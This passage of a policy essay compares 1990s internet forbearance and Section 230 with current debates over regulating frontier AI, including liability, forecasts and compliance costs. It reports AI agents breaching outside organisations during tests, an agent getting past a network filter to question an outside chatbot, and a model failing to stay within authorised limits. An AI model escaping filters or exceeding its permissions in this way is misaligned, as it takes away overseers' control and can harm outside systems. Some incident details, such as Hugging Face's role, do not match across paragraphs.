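At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

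These incidents are evidence that agents can reach outside systems without anyone telling them to. The known damage was limited and both companies stopped the tests or training involved, so they aren't a sign that a catastrophe is close. Someone who favours waiting could cite them as proof that developers can notice and correct a problem. But Hugging Face went public first, and a faster or quieter attack might not have left OpenAI time to respond.

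### What companies knew

Carson says Congress could not have imagined in 1996 what the internet would become. America Online's report to investors that September suggests that people foresaw some of the problems. The company warned that governments might pass laws on content and privacy, and that illegal uses of online services were attracting public attention. It also described the law on its liability for what customers posted as "currently unsettled", more than seven months after Section 230 had become law. But the report was about costs to America Online, and did not mention compulsive use or children's mental health.

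AI developers publicly describe much worse possibilities. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman agreed with it. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that month, warning that AI could kill everyone. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability and restricted access to its full capabilities.

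Developers have some commercial reason to warn about risk, because a frightening product also sounds powerful. But that motive can't easily explain why OpenAI shelved a planned release in October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Whatever the developers' motives, legislators in 2026 have been warned of the risk.

### Disputed forecasts, existing law and compliance costs

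Experts disagree widely about how much risk AI poses. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at 0.38 percent. Most participants answered before ChatGPT existed, and the institute has since said that the typical expert is underestimating how fast AI is improving. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, still denies that language models can lead to human-level intelligence.

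The disagreement matters less than it seems when deciding whether to take the risk seriously, because a 0.38 percent chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of about 30 million. It matters more when choosing a law, because no forecast shows that a particular rule would reduce the danger.

Cruz's point that existing law already covers AI has support from Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, who said, according to Brookings, that "there is no AI exception to the laws on the books." But the incidents of 2026 are harder for existing law to handle. The federal hacking law mainly covers intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this one. Hugging Face could perhaps sue for negligence, but the law on faulty software gives it little to rely on. CSIS notes that when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian its software had failed to recognise, prosecutors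 charged the person behind the wheel and not the company.

Existing law also does little to make companies share bad news. According to CSIS, many companies joined a federal programme for exchanging information about cyber threats, but few contributed anything useful. Aviation does better, because airlines and manufacturers report to an independent research organisation that keeps their names confidential. To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their incidents, but a company with less of a reputation to protect might have kept quiet.

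The last objection is that safety rules protect the leading companies. If audits and reports cost $10 million a year, OpenAI would spend about 0.014 percent of its reported revenue on them, while a rival with $50 million in revenue would spend 20 percent. This is a good reason to exempt small developers, and the draft bill of June 2026 did so by applying its safety duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is based on computing instead, so the act could cover an open-weight challenger that trains large models but earns very little.

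### Which differences weaken which argument?

The cost of entry weakens the case for waiting to regulate AI. Cruz and Thierer say that light rules let newcomers in, and in 1996 someone with a few hundred thousand dollars could take advantage of such rules. Most newcomers now lack the capital to compete in frontier AI, whatever the rules are. The argument still applies to small firms that build on other companies' models, and a state law on how businesses use AI could hurt those firms badly. The possibility of sudden harm also counts against waiting.

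Other differences weaken Carson's analogy. Section 230 probably doesn't cover what a model writes, so judges are already working out the liability rules they never developed for platforms. Congress also knows which companies would gain from preemption and what those companies say they fear, whereas in 1996 it was shielding an infant industry whose future it could not foresee. Carson can reply that this knowledge would make the mistake less excusable, and that a company with $70 billion in revenue would defend a shield more fiercely than Yahoo could have in 1996.

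The size of AI companies is another argument against giving them immunity. America Online's quarterly high share price rose from about $10 in the summer of 1994 to $71 in the spring of 1996, while the company still considered its legal position unsettled. AI developers have grown even larger without such immunity.

Supporters and critics of early internet forbearance both have trouble applying its lessons to catastrophic risk from AI, because they draw those lessons from harms such as libel, lost privacy and addictive design. The success of American websites is not evidence that a developer can keep hundreds of AI agents inside a test environment, and the failures of Section 230 don't show which safety rules would help.

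The federal government is a customer of four frontier developers, so it may go easy on a supplier it needs, or press that supplier for capabilities a cautious company would hold back. This is another problem for both Cruz, who relies on the government to enforce existing law, and Carson, who wants it to write and run a new framework.
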